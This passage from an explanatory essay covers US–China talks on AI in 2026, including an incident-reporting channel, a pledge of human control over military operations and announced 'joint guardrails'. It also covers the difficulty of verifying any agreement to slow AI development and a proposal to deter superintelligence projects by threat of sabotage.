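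The two governments had already begun to talk about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed it during trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks and agreed on a channel for reporting major AI incidents, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The governments later set the next round for 27 November. Bessent wanted it to cover human control, incident alerts and ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

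Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

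The next day Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said the technology "may be too super", though he had told a summit in Shenzhen that week that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails' contents or when negotiations would begin. None of the announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI. The talks could still help if the two countries are in an assurance game, because each would learn how seriously the other takes the danger.

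### What each side could check

An agreement to slow down would need better evidence than announcements. The number of large data centres is probably the easiest thing to check, because their size and power use make them hard to hide. But inspectors would also need to know who is using them. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which is why the American limits of November also covered overseas data centres.

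Activity inside a data centre is much harder to see. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Diverting half a percent of computing power could break Gan's strictest rule, and few governments would let a rival's inspectors look closely enough to detect it. A limit on only the largest training runs would be easier to check, but it would need regular revision if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, better algorithms and chips eventually make big data centres unnecessary.

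The promise to keep humans in military decisions may be the hardest to verify. A country could change the software that controls a weapon without any outward sign, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still technically involved. The incident channel has a similar weakness, since each government learns only what the other chooses to report.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that relies on threats instead of trust. Countries would deter one another from building superintelligence by being ready to sabotage any project that tried, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study but could fail dangerously. If defences against cyberattacks improved, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it had misjudged what was inside.
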